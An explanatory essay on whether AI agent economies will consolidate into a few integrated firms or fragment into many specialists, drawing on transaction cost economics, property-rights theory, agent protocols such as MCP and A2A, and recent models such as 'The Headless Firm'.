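# Will economies of AI agents consolidate into a few integrated systems or stay fragmented?

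## Why firms make some things and buy others

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools and other services. Some agents write software, while others compare prices, negotiate with suppliers or pay bills for the person or company that deployed them. The agent economy is the part of economic activity in which agents do the work, the buying or the selling. A few companies might own everything from the underlying AI models to the customer's account, or thousands of independent companies might sell specialised services to one another's agents.

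AI agents make it cheaper both to buy from other firms and to do work in-house. An agent can find an outside supplier, agree terms and check the delivery, but it can also brief, schedule and monitor work inside a company. Economists have studied this choice, which they call the make-or-buy decision, since the 1930s. For example, a car maker can stamp its own door panels or order them from another company. Owning successive stages of production is called vertical integration, and it is very common. *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (Lafontaine and Slade, 2007) estimates that transactions inside firms in the United States are worth roughly as much as transactions in markets.

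### Coase's question and Williamson's answer

The British economist Ronald Coase first asked why firms make some things and buy others. *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) starts from the textbook account, in which prices direct resources. If a type of labour earns more in one use than in another, workers move until the difference disappears. Inside a firm, however, workers change departments because a manager tells them to. If prices can coordinate production without managers, it is odd that managers exist.

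Coase argued that firms make some things themselves because using a market has costs. A buyer has to find the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A longer contract saves some of this work, but the buyer doesn't yet know exactly what will be useful years later. An employment contract avoids this problem because the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits and the employer decides the details later. The costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms, checking the work and enforcing the deal are now called transaction costs. Internal coordination costs are the costs of directing and monitoring work inside one firm and keeping those doing it informed, which Coase thought rise as the firm grows. A firm expands until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

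Coase's article lists the telephone and the telegraph among the changes that enlarge firms, since they reduce the cost of organising work over a distance. But Coase adds in a footnote that most inventions change both the cost of organising and the cost of using prices, so firms will shrink if the telephone cuts the cost of using prices by more. Likewise, AI agents could enlarge or shrink firms, depending on which cost they cut more.

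For several decades economists cited Coase's idea more than they used it, partly because nobody could say in advance which transactions would be costly. From the 1970s onward, the economist Oliver Williamson offered a way to predict this from a transaction's asset specificity, uncertainty and frequency. Asset specificity is how much value an investment loses if its owner must use it with a different partner. Uncertainty matters because a contract cannot cover events that neither side foresees. Frequency matters because running a department is worthwhile only if the firm needs its output often enough. His reasoning about all three assumed opportunism, meaning that some people will mislead a partner or go back on an understanding when it benefits them, and that nobody can reliably tell in advance who they are.

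Williamson worried most about hold-up, in which one side uses the other's sunk, specific investment to demand better terms. Suppose a parts maker spends $100,000 on a tool that stamps panels for one car model, and the tool would be worth $30,000 to anybody else. The car maker can then demand a lower price, because the parts maker is better off accepting any deal that earns more than $30,000 from the tool than walking away. The parts maker can also charge more in the week of a product launch, when the car maker has no other source of panels. Competition before the investment doesn't prevent hold-up because, as Lafontaine and Slade point out, there may be many possible partners beforehand, but afterwards the two sides have only each other. A parts maker that expects this will buy a cheaper general-purpose tool, insist on a long contract, or sell itself to the car maker.

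Lafontaine and Slade also note that writers in this tradition usually assume common ownership solves hold-up, often without explaining how. An employee with rare training can also pressure an employer for better terms. Lafontaine and Slade think the problem is probably smaller inside a firm, where someone has the authority to give orders, but it does not disappear.

Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore took up that gap in what economists call property-rights theory, which examines how ownership changes what each side invests before bargaining begins. An asset's owner decides how it is used in situations the contract doesn't cover, and so has the better fallback if talks fail. In the simple version that Lafontaine and Slade set out, each side ends up with its fallback plus half the gains from trading. Suppose each unit of investment by a supplier adds 10 to the joint value, and investing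 *i* units costs *i*²/2, so that 10 units would be best for the pair. Each unit also adds 6 to what the supplier could earn elsewhere if it owns the plant, but only 2 if the buyer owns it. The supplier's return on a unit is half the sum of the joint gain and the fallback gain, so it invests 8 units as an independent firm and 6 as a division of the buyer. The buyer invests more when it owns the plant. Integration is therefore better when the buyer's investment matters more, and separation is better when the supplier's does. In Williamson's account, by contrast, more specificity always favours integration.

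### The comparison as an inequality

Williamson's version reduces to a comparison of two totals. A firm buys when

outside production cost + transaction cost < inside production cost + internal coordination cost

and makes the thing itself otherwise. Suppose a specialist would do a piece of work for 80, and that finding, contracting with and checking the specialist costs another 30. Doing the work in-house costs 100, because the company's own staff have less practice at it, and directing them costs 5. Buying comes to 110 and making to 105, so the company makes.

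Now agents halve the transaction cost to 15. Buying costs 95 against 105 for doing the work in-house, so the company switches to the specialist. But the company's own managers can use agents too, and if that saves more than 10 of the 105, the company takes the work back, as it would if the in-house cost fell to 88. The specialist can also use agents, and if they cut its production cost from 80 to 70, buying costs 85 and wins again. The boundary between making and buying moves only when agents save more on one side than on the other.

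Much writing about agents focuses on transaction costs. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues observe in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost. They expect make-or-buy boundaries to shift significantly as a result. That is reasonable, but lower transaction costs alone don't determine the direction of the shift because, as Coase noted in a footnote, an invention can also change the cost of organizing work inside a firm.

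The parts of the transaction cost will not all fall at the same speed. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) accept that agents make it cheaper to search for suppliers, assemble their services into a workflow, watch the intermediate results and change the plan when a step fails. But they argue that although software can pass a draft audit opinion between companies in a second, somebody must still establish that it is correct and answer for it if it is not. Where checking is expensive and responsibility is hard to transfer, they expect the work to stay under one organisation's control even though the technology would allow a split. Their argument is theoretical, with worked illustrations but no data. If they are right, the 30 in the example above may fall to 25 for audits but to 5 for extracting text from invoices.

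Critics of transaction cost economics have long complained that its central term is imprecise. *Why Transaction Cost Economics Failed and How to Fix It* (Li, 2024) argues that "transaction cost" has no agreed definition and that economists struggle to separate it from production cost. This makes transaction costs hard to measure on their own, but it matters less when comparing the total cost of making something with the total cost of buying it. If an economist counts a quality check on a supplier's work as a production cost instead of a transaction cost, the total cost of buying stays the same.

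### Testing the theory

Researchers rarely observe transaction costs directly. They test the theory indirectly, by measuring features that should raise the costs of using a market and checking whether firms integrate more where those features are strong. The measures are often rough. Many come from interviews or postal surveys in which managers rate, say, how specialised a part is on a scale of 1 to 10.

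Some coal power stations, known as mine-mouth plants, stand right beside the mine that supplies them. This saves on transport but makes each side depend on the other, because the mine has no comparable customer nearby and the plant would pay much more to haul coal from elsewhere. The theory predicts that pairs with this location-based asset specificity will avoid buying and selling coal one load at a time. The American economist Paul Joskow tested this in two studies. A descriptive study from 1985 found a statistically significant association between closeness of plant to mine and common ownership. *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments* (Joskow 1987) examined 277 contracts between separately owned coal suppliers and electric utilities, and found that the parties committed to longer contracts where investments specific to the relationship mattered more.

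The second result matters because two firms with a great deal to lose from each other can protect themselves with a long contract instead of merging. In *The Determinants of Coal Contract Duration for the Powder River Basin*, Kerkvliet and Shogren (2001) found much the same in a major western coalfield. Contracts ran longer where mines had made specific investments in reserves and where utilities had built generating units for a particular coal, although not every result fitted the theory.

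Lafontaine and Slade gathered the evidence from many industries. In all five studies they list on specialised physical equipment, it went with more integration, significantly so in three. Six of the seven studies on specialised skills and knowledge found a significant effect in the predicted direction, and the exception concerned shoe manufacturers and their shops. They conclude that "the weight of the evidence is overwhelming" on a manufacturer's choice between making its inputs and buying them. The evidence is weakest for location, where only one of the three studies they list, Joskow's on coal, has a significant result.

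Lafontaine and Slade's tables record whether an effect was positive and significant, but not how large it was. This supports the claim that specific investments push firms towards integration, but a forecast about agents also needs to predict how far a boundary will move when some cost falls by half. They also report cases that favour independence. In a study of British manufacturing by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors, buyers that did a lot of research tended to own their suppliers, while suppliers that did a lot of research tended to stay independent, as property-rights theory predicts. Restaurant and retail chains similarly leave an outlet to an independent owner where that owner's effort matters most, and run more outlets themselves where the brand is worth more. If the quality of a specialised AI agent depends mainly on the work of the small firm that builds it, this evidence is a reason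 to doubt that a large buyer would gain by absorbing the firm.

The most serious objection to the coal studies, and to most of the others, is that firms choose their investments and contracts together. A utility that already plans to own a mine, or to sign a thirty-year deal with it, has good reason to build next door. The commitment then produces the specific investment, and the correlation between them is weak evidence about hold-up. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, addresses this problem by using a change that the utilities did not choose. The Clean Air Act Amendment of 1990, a US air pollution law, altered how closely some utilities depended on particular coal suppliers. Kacker used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in contracts among the affected utilities with the change among the rest, and found wide support for the theory. The study covers one industry,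 and Kacker claims only that the design is arguably less exposed to the objection, but it makes the coal results hard to dismiss as mere correlation.

### The layers of the agent economy

In the agent economy, firms face the make-or-buy question at five layers: models, protocols, orchestrators, specialised agents and platforms. Models are the large general-purpose AI systems that do the reasoning. Training a model has a large fixed cost, while Shahidi and colleagues note that running agents on top of it incurs mostly variable costs. Protocols are shared technical standards that let agents, tools and services with different owners work together. Orchestrators are firms or systems that take a user's goal and assign parts of it to agents. Specialised agents do particular jobs, such as legal research or customer service. Platforms, such as online shops, job sites and banks, have the customers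 and data.

One company can operate in several layers. OpenAI and Anthropic build models and also sell agents that run on them. Firms such as Harvey, which makes legal software, and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, have built on other companies' models. A legal software firm that adapts its product closely to one company's model has made a specific investment, like the parts maker's tool.

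The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to tools and data. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and in December 2025 handed it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that oversees open-source projects. A company that wants agents to use its product runs an MCP server, a program that lists the available actions, each with a name, a description and its required inputs. The application connects to the server and passes the list to the model. When the model chooses an action and fills in the inputs, the application sends the request to the server and returns the result to the model. Before such a standard existed, developers had to write a separate connector for every pairing of application and tool, so ten applications and fifty tools would have needed 500 connectors. With MCP, each application and each tool needs one implementation, or 60 in all.

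The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects one agent to another. Google announced it in April 2025 and transferred it to the Linux Foundation that June. An agent that offers its services publishes an "agent card", a short file listing its skills, its address and how to log in. Another agent reads the card and sends a request. The two can then exchange messages and status updates until the work is delivered, which may take seconds or days. Using A2A is more like hiring a contractor than picking up a tool, as with MCP, because the agent doing the work may ask questions and does not have to reveal its model, memory or tools.

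Both protocols lower transaction costs. They also reduce asset specificity, because a service that follows a common standard can work with many buyers. But hold-up can recur at another layer. Hydari and Muzaffar point out that a specialist connected through an open protocol still depends on the orchestrator to find it, choose it over rivals and bring it users. The specialist may spend heavily to suit one orchestrator's ranking and routing rules. Once it has, the orchestrator can take a larger share of the proceeds or offer its own version of the service, even though the technical interface stays open.

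### Three possible outcomes

People often confuse vertical integration, which is about how many stages of production one firm owns, with concentration, which means that a few firms hold most of the sales in one layer or market. Either can occur without the other. If three model makers shared the entire market for models and sold to thousands of independent agent firms, there would be concentration with little integration. There would be integration with little concentration if a hundred companies each ran their own models, agents and shops.

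In a consolidated outcome, a few firms own and run most layers. A user's request would go to one company's orchestrator, which would pass the work to the company's own agents, running on its own model and buying through its own shop. In a fragmented outcome, many independent firms trade with each other at every layer, and a single request might involve a dozen companies that had never dealt with one another. In a layered outcome, a few firms hold some layers while many compete in others. A few firms might supply most models because of the fixed cost of training, while thousands of suppliers offer legal, medical and accounting agents.

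Firms that sell agents may not always rely on other firms' models. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether successful agent sellers will build their own, either to gain from scale or because owning both the agent and the model brings advantages that a contract cannot. If owning a model proves essential, they expect concentration among agent sellers to resemble that among model makers today.

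## The Headless Firm: a model that predicts many specialised agents

In some industries, agents may make it cheaper to buy work from many outside specialists than to keep the same range of skills in-house. *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) models when this would happen. In a headless firm, one part takes the user's request, other parts carry it out, and a thin layer of shared standards connects the two, so the work can go to many small companies. Klein and Wieczorek disclose a commercial interest in the argument, as founders of Mantix, a company that builds infrastructure for business agents.

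The model adds up three costs of coordinating many providers:

total coordination cost = integration + verification + governance

Integration is building and maintaining connections between providers. Verification is checking that results are correct and follow the rules. Governance covers audits and permissions. Klein and Wieczorek assume that governance costs the same per task whether or not providers share a protocol, so the comparison depends on integration and verification.

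### Connecting the providers

A shared protocol reduces the number of connectors here as MCP does between applications and tools, except that any provider may need to work with any other. Without a protocol, each pair of providers that work together needs its own connector, so 10 providers need up to 45 connectors and 50 need up to 1,225. This maximum grows roughly with the square of the number of providers. With a protocol, each provider needs one connection, so 10 providers need 10 and 50 need 50. Few providers need to work with all the others, so the actual difference is smaller, but it still widens quickly as providers are added.

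Companies have tried something similar before by splitting their software into services that called one another. Some routed all messages through a central program with rigid data formats, which broke whenever a connected system changed. Two services could also use the same field name for different things. Klein and Wieczorek expect language models to handle these problems better, because a model can translate between formats and rewrite a connector when one side changes.

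Klein and Wieczorek predict that adding one more provider will take about the same amount of work however many the system already has. Comparing engineers' time logs for a company's older software with those for its agent systems could test this, but they have not done so. They report that connecting a tool through MCP often takes a roughly constant amount of work, but cite only the protocol's specification. Their other evidence is that companies can swap one search provider or drafting model for another without changing what the user sees, which they acknowledge is anecdotal.

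Many MCP servers take more work to use than one simple connection. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that most published servers don't run without extra work. In the largest attempt to fix this, MCPZoo had agents try to repair 64,611 servers, after which researchers could run 37,288 of them.

Connections also need upkeep. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the whole public MCP registry as of August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or address, and 40.6% had done so without changing any identifier. The registry doesn't record changes to the tools themselves, so the share of servers that changed could be higher. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) found that about 12% of descriptions changed within 30 days, and that the most active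 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes. These changes make each connection more work to maintain, but an orchestrator still has only one connection per server to repair, rather than one for each of the 1,225 pairs.

However, the system needs more computation as tools are added, because the model has to read their descriptions before choosing one. In tests in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), the descriptions of 120 tools took up more than 166,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, for two Qwen models. One of the models needed over 100 seconds to choose and call one of 120 tools, and over 200 seconds with 180. As the set grew, the share of requests in which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%. An orchestrator can avoid this by showing the model a short list, but the orchestrator then decides which specialists the model considers.

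### Checking the work

Suppose a company asks an orchestrator to move an employee to another country. One agent applies for the visa, another rents a flat, another ships the furniture and another handles the tax registration. Some checks concern a single agent, such as whether the visa form is complete. Others compare the agents' work, such as whether the lease begins before the furniture arrives. For a task that involves *k* providers, Klein and Wieczorek put the cost of checking at

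b·k^γ + d·q·k²

The first term covers the checks on individual providers. The exponent γ shows how far providers can share the same tests. At γ = 0 one set of tests covers any number of providers, and at γ = 1 each extra provider costs as much to check as the one before. The second term covers checks between providers, and *q* is the share of providers whose work someone must reconcile. The constants *b* and *d* are the prices of the two kinds of check.

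With four providers, γ = 0.5 and both prices set to 1, the individual checks cost 2. At *q* = 0.05 the comparisons add 0.8, for a total of 2.8. At *q* = 0.5 they add 8, for a total of 10. The table extends the example to tasks with more providers.

| Providers in the task (*k*) | Cost at *q* = 0.05 | Cost at *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 10 |
| 8 | 6.0 | 34.8 |
| 16 | 16.8 | 132 |

Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect outside specialists to do well where agents mostly read information or make reversible changes. Examples are research and drafting sales messages that a person approves before they go into the customer database. They expect little change in bank settlement or core accounting, where every entry has to agree with the others.

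However, agents are moving away from read-only work. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 public MCP tools and estimated their use from downloads. Tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of these support medium-stakes tasks such as editing files, which is often reversible, so much of this work may still suit outside specialists. Financial transactions, which Stein also found growing fast, are harder to hand over to them.

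The mathematics is weaker than the intuition behind it, because Klein and Wieczorek assume that γ is below 1 and acknowledge that they have not derived this. They argue that companies can reuse tests, so the cost of extending the set of tests grows more slowly than the number of providers. But if the cost of covering each extra provider grew as the square root of *k*, the total would grow as *k*^1.5. For γ to be below 1, each extra provider must cost less to check than the last, and they offer no measurements of whether it does.

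"The Headless Firm" also defines *q* in two ways. One is the probability that a task needs reconciling, which fits the formula if reconciling then involves every provider. The other is the fraction of providers that depend on each other, *m*/*k*. If *m* providers must all agree, the number of comparisons grows as *m*², which equals *q*²*k*² rather than *qk*². In the example with *q* = 0.5, the total would then be 6 instead of 10.

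Klein and Wieczorek's main warning is that the system becomes unstable if *q* grows in proportion to *n*, the number of providers in the whole market. This cannot happen, because neither a fraction nor a probability can exceed 1. With four providers per task and the prices above, checking can never cost more than 18, however many providers the market has. The cost can still rise sharply if tasks involve more providers. In the table, going from four to sixteen multiplies it by six even when *q* stays at 0.05. This also undermines their claim that the headless arrangement is stable if and only if the cost of checking grows more slowly than the number of providers in a task, because with any fixed *q* above zero the cost eventually grows faster. The model still supports the more modest result that outside specialists are cheap to coordinate when a task involves few of them and they rarely depend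 on each other.

Computer scientists have found a similar pattern in verifying monitors, the programs that watch an agent and block forbidden steps. According to *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026), verifying a set of monitors stays manageable when they watch different events or run one after another. When they watch the same events, the work can grow exponentially, although the small monitors in common use are still practical to check. Dependence between parts could therefore add more work than the *k*² term allows for.

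Klein and Wieczorek's other testable prediction is that coordination cost per task will stay roughly level as providers join the market. This requires the number of tasks to grow too, because the cost of the connections is spread over the tasks that use them. Fifty connections spread over 1,000 tasks cost as much per task as ten spread over 200. If cost per task rises sharply instead, they expect work to move back into larger firms.

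### How cheap checking can become

Computers can already do some checking cheaply. With the method in *VeriHarness* (2026), picking the best of several attempts at a long professional task cost $1.44 per task with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and $3.92 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The method still let through some errors that every attempt shared.

Checking in regulated companies is harder to automate. *The Checking Problem* (2026) found that people had to review all the output of a tool that didn't indicate its confidence. When the tool cited its sources and stated its confidence, they had to review only 49%. Having the tool also check its own work reduced this only to 44%, took 2.3 times as long and exceeded the limit on errors.

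Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this to be the main constraint on the use of agents. They argue that the cost of automating a task keeps falling, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time, which does not get much cheaper. They also warn that using AI to check AI gives false confidence when both have the same blind spots. If they are right, *b* and *d* in Klein and Wieczorek's formula would stay high while the price of the work fell, and companies would have good reason to avoid tasks that cross many boundaries.

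The companies that build the leading models rely on automated checking. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, of which staff review about 50. This shows that one company can cut its own checking costs drastically, although the figures don't measure how many errors get through. Cheaper verification therefore helps large firms as well as markets.

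### Who owns the specialists

Klein and Wieczorek expect the agent economy to be structured like an hourglass. At the wide top, each user has a personal interface that turns a request into a plan, collects missing details and shows what will change before anything irreversible happens. At the wide bottom, many specialised agents compete for the work. The narrow middle is a protocol that passes on instructions, enforces permissions and keeps records, much as the internet's layers narrow to a few standards. Specialists that follow the protocol can replace one another, and a small company can offer an interface or a specialised agent without building the rest.

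The cost equations do not specify who owns the specialists. One company could own all 50 providers, connect them through MCP and need the same 50 connections. The equations show that a protocol makes it cheaper to divide work into parts, but they do not show that different firms would own those parts.

Technical divisions often lead to organisational ones. Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, reviewed 142 studies of whether people whose tasks depend on each other also tend to share an employer, an office or regular communication. Among the studies that described how industries and firms were organised, 70% strongly supported this pattern, 22% partly supported it and 8% did not. Some firms deliberately kept separable parts in-house, while others worked closely with long-term outside partners. Colfer and Baldwin also concluded that in fast-changing industries, firms are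 likely to do better if they understand more of the product than they make themselves. A firm that buys its legal or technical work from specialists may therefore still have to pay for some of that expertise in-house.

### Fast-changing and stable fields

The case for separate ownership depends on how quickly knowledge goes out of date. Klein and Wieczorek accept that agents also help managers supervise more people, which favours larger firms in Williamson's 1967 model of control loss in hierarchies. They expect this effect to dominate in logistics, manufacturing and routine transaction processing, where good practice changes slowly. In medicine, law, compliance and software engineering, they expect work to move to outside specialists.

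"The Headless Firm" argues that a company doing its own legal work has to update its tools every time the rules change, while a specialist can spread that cost over hundreds of clients. The specialist can also release an update without testing it against everything else a large company runs. And a client can drop a poor supplier more easily than it can close one of its own departments, where careers and past spending are at stake.

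A simple formula from *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), a study of legal services, makes the trade-off clearer. A company should do a category of work itself if its yearly volume is at least

fixed yearly cost ÷ (outside price − inside cost per unit)

Suppose a company must spend $60,000 a year to maintain the expertise to review contracts, and each review costs $200 in-house or $500 from an outside specialist. The company saves money by doing the work itself if it has more than 200 contracts a year. If the law starts changing faster and the fixed cost doubles, the threshold rises to 400, and more companies will buy reviews from specialists. If agents then halve the fixed cost, the threshold returns to 200. But if the fixed cost is $60,000 and agents cut the specialist's price from $500 to $300, the threshold rises to 600. Klein and Wieczorek, like Coase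 on the telephone, leave the overall direction open. They give reasons to expect that outside specialists will gain more in fast-changing fields, but they don't estimate how large the effects will be.

Some evidence for their view predates AI agents. In *Technological Change and the Make-or-Buy Decision*, Bartel, Lach and Sicherman (2014) studied Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2002. They reasoned that a firm hesitates to buy a machine that will soon be obsolete, while a supplier with many customers can recover the cost sooner. They measured technological change by the number of US patents likely to be used in each industry, which Spanish firms' outsourcing decisions could hardly have influenced. A 10% increase in patents raised the probability that a firm outsourced some production by 1.7 percentage points, against an average of 43%. When they randomly assigned firms the patent counts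 of other, similar industries, the effect almost always disappeared.

The effect on the amount of outsourcing was much smaller. Among firms that already outsourced, the same increase in patents raised outsourcing's share of costs by less than 0.2 percentage points, from an average of 16%. So faster change led some firms to start buying from outside, but there is little sign that it led them to outsource most of their work. The suppliers also had an advantage because they produced more of a given part than their customers did. If the same holds for agents, rapid change could lead buyers to outsource work and still leave only a few specialists in each line of work.

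Coding agents may also reduce the need to buy software. Klein and Wieczorek acknowledge that a company can now build a small program for one purpose and discard it afterwards. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) explains that buying software has often been attractive because a seller can spread development costs over many customers, an advantage that shrinks as development gets cheaper. Updates, support and compatibility with other systems would still be worth paying for. Knowledge decay therefore protects specialists such as tax advisers, whose products need constant updating, better than specialists whose products were merely expensive to build.

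### How control could return to the centre

Klein and Wieczorek describe four ways in which a market of specialists could become centralised again. In the first, an orchestrator stops being a neutral go-between. If it controls how specialists prove their identity, build a reputation or get chosen, it can charge them for access. An open protocol helps prevent this, but only if no single company controls the protocol or adds private extensions to it.

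The other three concern people, mistakes and legal responsibility. An interface that changes with every request may be tiring to use, which would bring back the effort it was supposed to save. Mistakes can also cost far more than computing. If an error would cost $1 million, a 0.1% chance of one adds $1,000 to the expected cost of a task, and cheaper computing would not reduce that. Mid-sized firms may become "trust boutiques", which leave the work to agents and charge for taking legal responsibility for the result. Klein and Wieczorek worry most about an orchestrator that controls access and also takes on this responsibility, because it would in effect be an integrated firm again.

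An open protocol also does not stop an orchestrator from demanding better terms from specialists that rely on it for customers. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Going Headless?*, add that an orchestrator can learn from users' requests which tools they need and where those tools fail. It needs no contract with the specialist, because it controls the screen where users make requests. It can also end a specialist's access, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the plugins it had introduced for outside companies in 2023. Hydari and Muzaffar also point out that a specialist can remain formally responsible for its work while the orchestrator holds the evidence needed to justify that work.

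Klein and Wieczorek expect "a small number of massive orchestrators", comparable to Amazon's cloud business or the payments company Stripe, alongside many narrow specialists. They expect firms that combine orchestration with doing the work to be squeezed out. They suggest that one orchestrator could in theory manage millions of agents, because it checks results instead of supervising each step. This is a layered outcome, with concentration in orchestration and competition among specialists.

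Klein and Wieczorek at one point call this structure "economically inevitable", although their conclusion makes it depend on open protocols and low-cost checking. Their argument supports only the conditional claim, and only for fast-changing work that is easy to check and rarely has to be reconciled across firms. They also expect orchestration to become a cheap commodity, with most of the value going to the interface and the specialists. A few very large companies could sell orchestration at low margins if customers could easily switch between them. But switching might mean moving a customer's data, permissions and records of which specialists did good work, and the paper's equations don't include the cost of moving them.

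## The argument for a few very large firms

The opposite forecast starts from the question of why firms stop growing. A larger firm can spread its fixed costs over more sales and may gain the power to raise prices, so economists have long had to explain why one firm does not produce everything. Most of their explanations concern people. Employees slack off or put their own careers first, and messages lose detail as they pass between departments. Much of what skilled workers know is tacit, so they cannot fully put it into words and struggle to pass it on.

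*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) argues that these limits seem to come from human nature and that AI agents may not share them. Agents can pass information to each other almost instantly. They have no inherent dislike of work, and developers could in principle train them to pursue the firm's goals, which would save much of the cost of monitoring them. Internal coordination costs would then fall towards zero, and a firm would buy only what outsiders could produce more cheaply. Hadfield and Koh offer this as a possibility for economists to study and do not estimate how likely it is.

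### Control loss in hierarchies

The best-known model of one such limit is in Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). One person cannot direct thousands of others, so a growing firm adds layers of managers who pass instructions down and reports up. Some information is lost at each layer. Williamson cited experiments in which people reproduced a story or drawing, each working from the previous person's version. In one, an owl had become recognisably a cat after 18 people redrew it.

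Suppose a fraction α of a manager's intentions survives each handover. A firm with *n* levels has *n* − 1 handovers, so the share of the top manager's intentions that the lowest level carries out is

α^(n−1)

With six levels, and therefore five handovers, 59% arrives if α is 0.9 and 95% if α is 0.99.

The difference greatly affects how big a firm can profitably become. Suppose each manager directs ten people and earns twice as much as they do. Production workers earn $20 an hour, and managers' pay adds about $5 to the cost of each hour of production work. That hour is worth $40 if the work matches the top manager's intentions exactly, and proportionately less if it does not.

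| Handovers | Production workers | Hourly profit per worker, α = 0.9 | Hourly profit per worker, α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | $4.16 | $13.81 |
| 4 | 10,000 | $1.24 | $13.42 |
| 5 | 100,000 | −$1.38 | $13.04 |

At 0.9, the firm is most profitable with 10,000 production workers, because one more level would turn its profit into a loss. At 0.99, it would still earn money on every worker with ten handovers and ten billion workers. Control loss would then no longer limit the firm's size, but the number of customers would.

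Williamson noted that control loss occurs even when everyone in the firm wants the same thing, and that conflicting goals make it worse. To avoid it, agents would need to communicate accurately as well as share the firm's goals. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) argue in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* that even tiny errors eventually ruin a firm. In their simulation, a manager gives orders based on slightly garbled reports, and the worker bases the next report on a slightly garbled request. Control collapsed within 100 rounds of decisions in eight of ten runs, and in the other two when they were run for longer.

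The collapse of control depends on the assumption that distortion grows more than proportionally as a manager's information gets worse. When van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn used a proportional relationship, control varied but did not collapse. They justified the stronger assumption with experiments on human memory, which may not describe software that can forward a complete record of its work. But the receiving agent still has to read that record, and models already slow down and overlook tools when given more than a hundred tool descriptions.

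Klein and Wieczorek object that Williamson held the firm's production methods fixed, which is unrealistic in fast-changing fields.

### Copying and merging

Successful companies rarely reproduce themselves. The essayist Gwern Branwen says this is because companies consist of people, who can't be copied. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) builds on this in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay about a future in which AI can do almost anything a person can. A firm could then copy its best engineer, or a whole team that worked well together, onto a thousand projects. It could afford to train each agent very deeply because it would spread the cost over all the copies.

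Patel expects copying to change management even more. Copies of an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, could replace the company's 30,000 middle managers and review every product decision. The central model could also absorb what its copies learned from customers and colleagues, which Patel calls merging. In Williamson's model, this would raise α and let each manager direct many more workers, so the firm would need fewer levels. Patel also asks why a company would pay another firm's markup when it could copy the necessary workers itself. Patel was 25% sure that the essay roughly described how such firms would work.

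Hadfield and Koh describe a related advantage of scale, which they call an automation feedback loop. As a firm's agents work, they produce data that the firm can use to improve them, and it can copy each improvement to all its agents at once. People also learn from experience, but one person can absorb only so much, and teaching others takes time. A firm whose costs fall as it produces more tends to take sales from smaller rivals, which concentrates the market.

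The feedback loop may be weaker than this suggests. Hadfield and Koh acknowledge that more data brings diminishing returns when firms use it to make predictions. They expect data from doing the work to be different, but provide no measurements. Klein and Wieczorek add that general-purpose models improve faster than any one firm can adapt them, so tools a firm has tuned on its own data soon fall behind.

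The loop also doesn't always favour the firm that uses the agents. Suppose a large company reviews 1,000 contracts a year, while an outside specialist reviews 1,000 for each of 300 clients. If its clients let it use their data, the specialist has 300 times as much to learn from. The company would then have more reason to buy reviews than to do its own, and contract review would become concentrated among specialists, with little vertical integration.

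Copying likewise gives a firm no advantage over rivals that can rent the same agent. Patel partly recognises this and expects companies to compete on intellectual property and industry data instead of staff. General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers or copy agents with the same skills, but it would still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the driving records used to train it. The copying argument therefore supports integration mainly where a company has valuable data that it will not share with a supplier.

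### Wider firms and sudden mergers

Agents could also lead firms into new industries. Hadfield and Koh suggest that what an agent learns in one field may help in others, and that cheaper coordination would let a firm maintain a wider range of capabilities (the skills and resources that help it compete). They draw on a model from *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age* (Chen, Elliott and Koh, 2023) and expect the model to become more relevant as AI improves.

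In this model, each firm holds some scarce capabilities, which determine how well it competes in different markets. Firms can merge to combine their capabilities, split them between new firms or acquire capabilities that nobody holds. An industry is stable when no such move would be profitable. Chen and colleagues find upper and lower bounds on the size of the largest firm in a stable industry, both of which jump at some point as markets come to value more of the same capabilities. According to Hadfield and Koh, a fall in the cost of keeping different capabilities together would also push the economy towards this point, where many specialised firms would give way to a few large ones operating across many industries.

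A much simpler example shows how a gradual change in cost can have a sudden effect. Ten firms each hold one capability. Any two capabilities in the same firm add 1 to its profit because they are useful together, but a firm with several capabilities also pays an organisation cost of *c* for each. Ten capabilities make 45 pairs, so merging all ten firms gains 45 and costs 10*c*, which is profitable once *c* drops below 4.5. Smaller mergers would still lose money at that point. With *c* at 4.4, combining five firms would gain 10 and cost 22, and combining nine would gain 36 and cost 39.6. As *c* falls from 10, the firms therefore have no reason to merge until it drops below 4.5, when all ten have a reason to merge at once.

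If firms could merge only two at a time, they would not merge until *c* fell below 0.5. But each capability added after that would be worth more than the last, so the ten firms would still end up as one. An increase in the value of each pair could cause the same consolidation even if *c* did not fall.

The jump depends on nearly all the capabilities being useful together. If they were useful only in groups of three, the firms would form groups of three and stop. Neither the model nor the example shows whether AI makes legal research, logistics and product design useful to one another.

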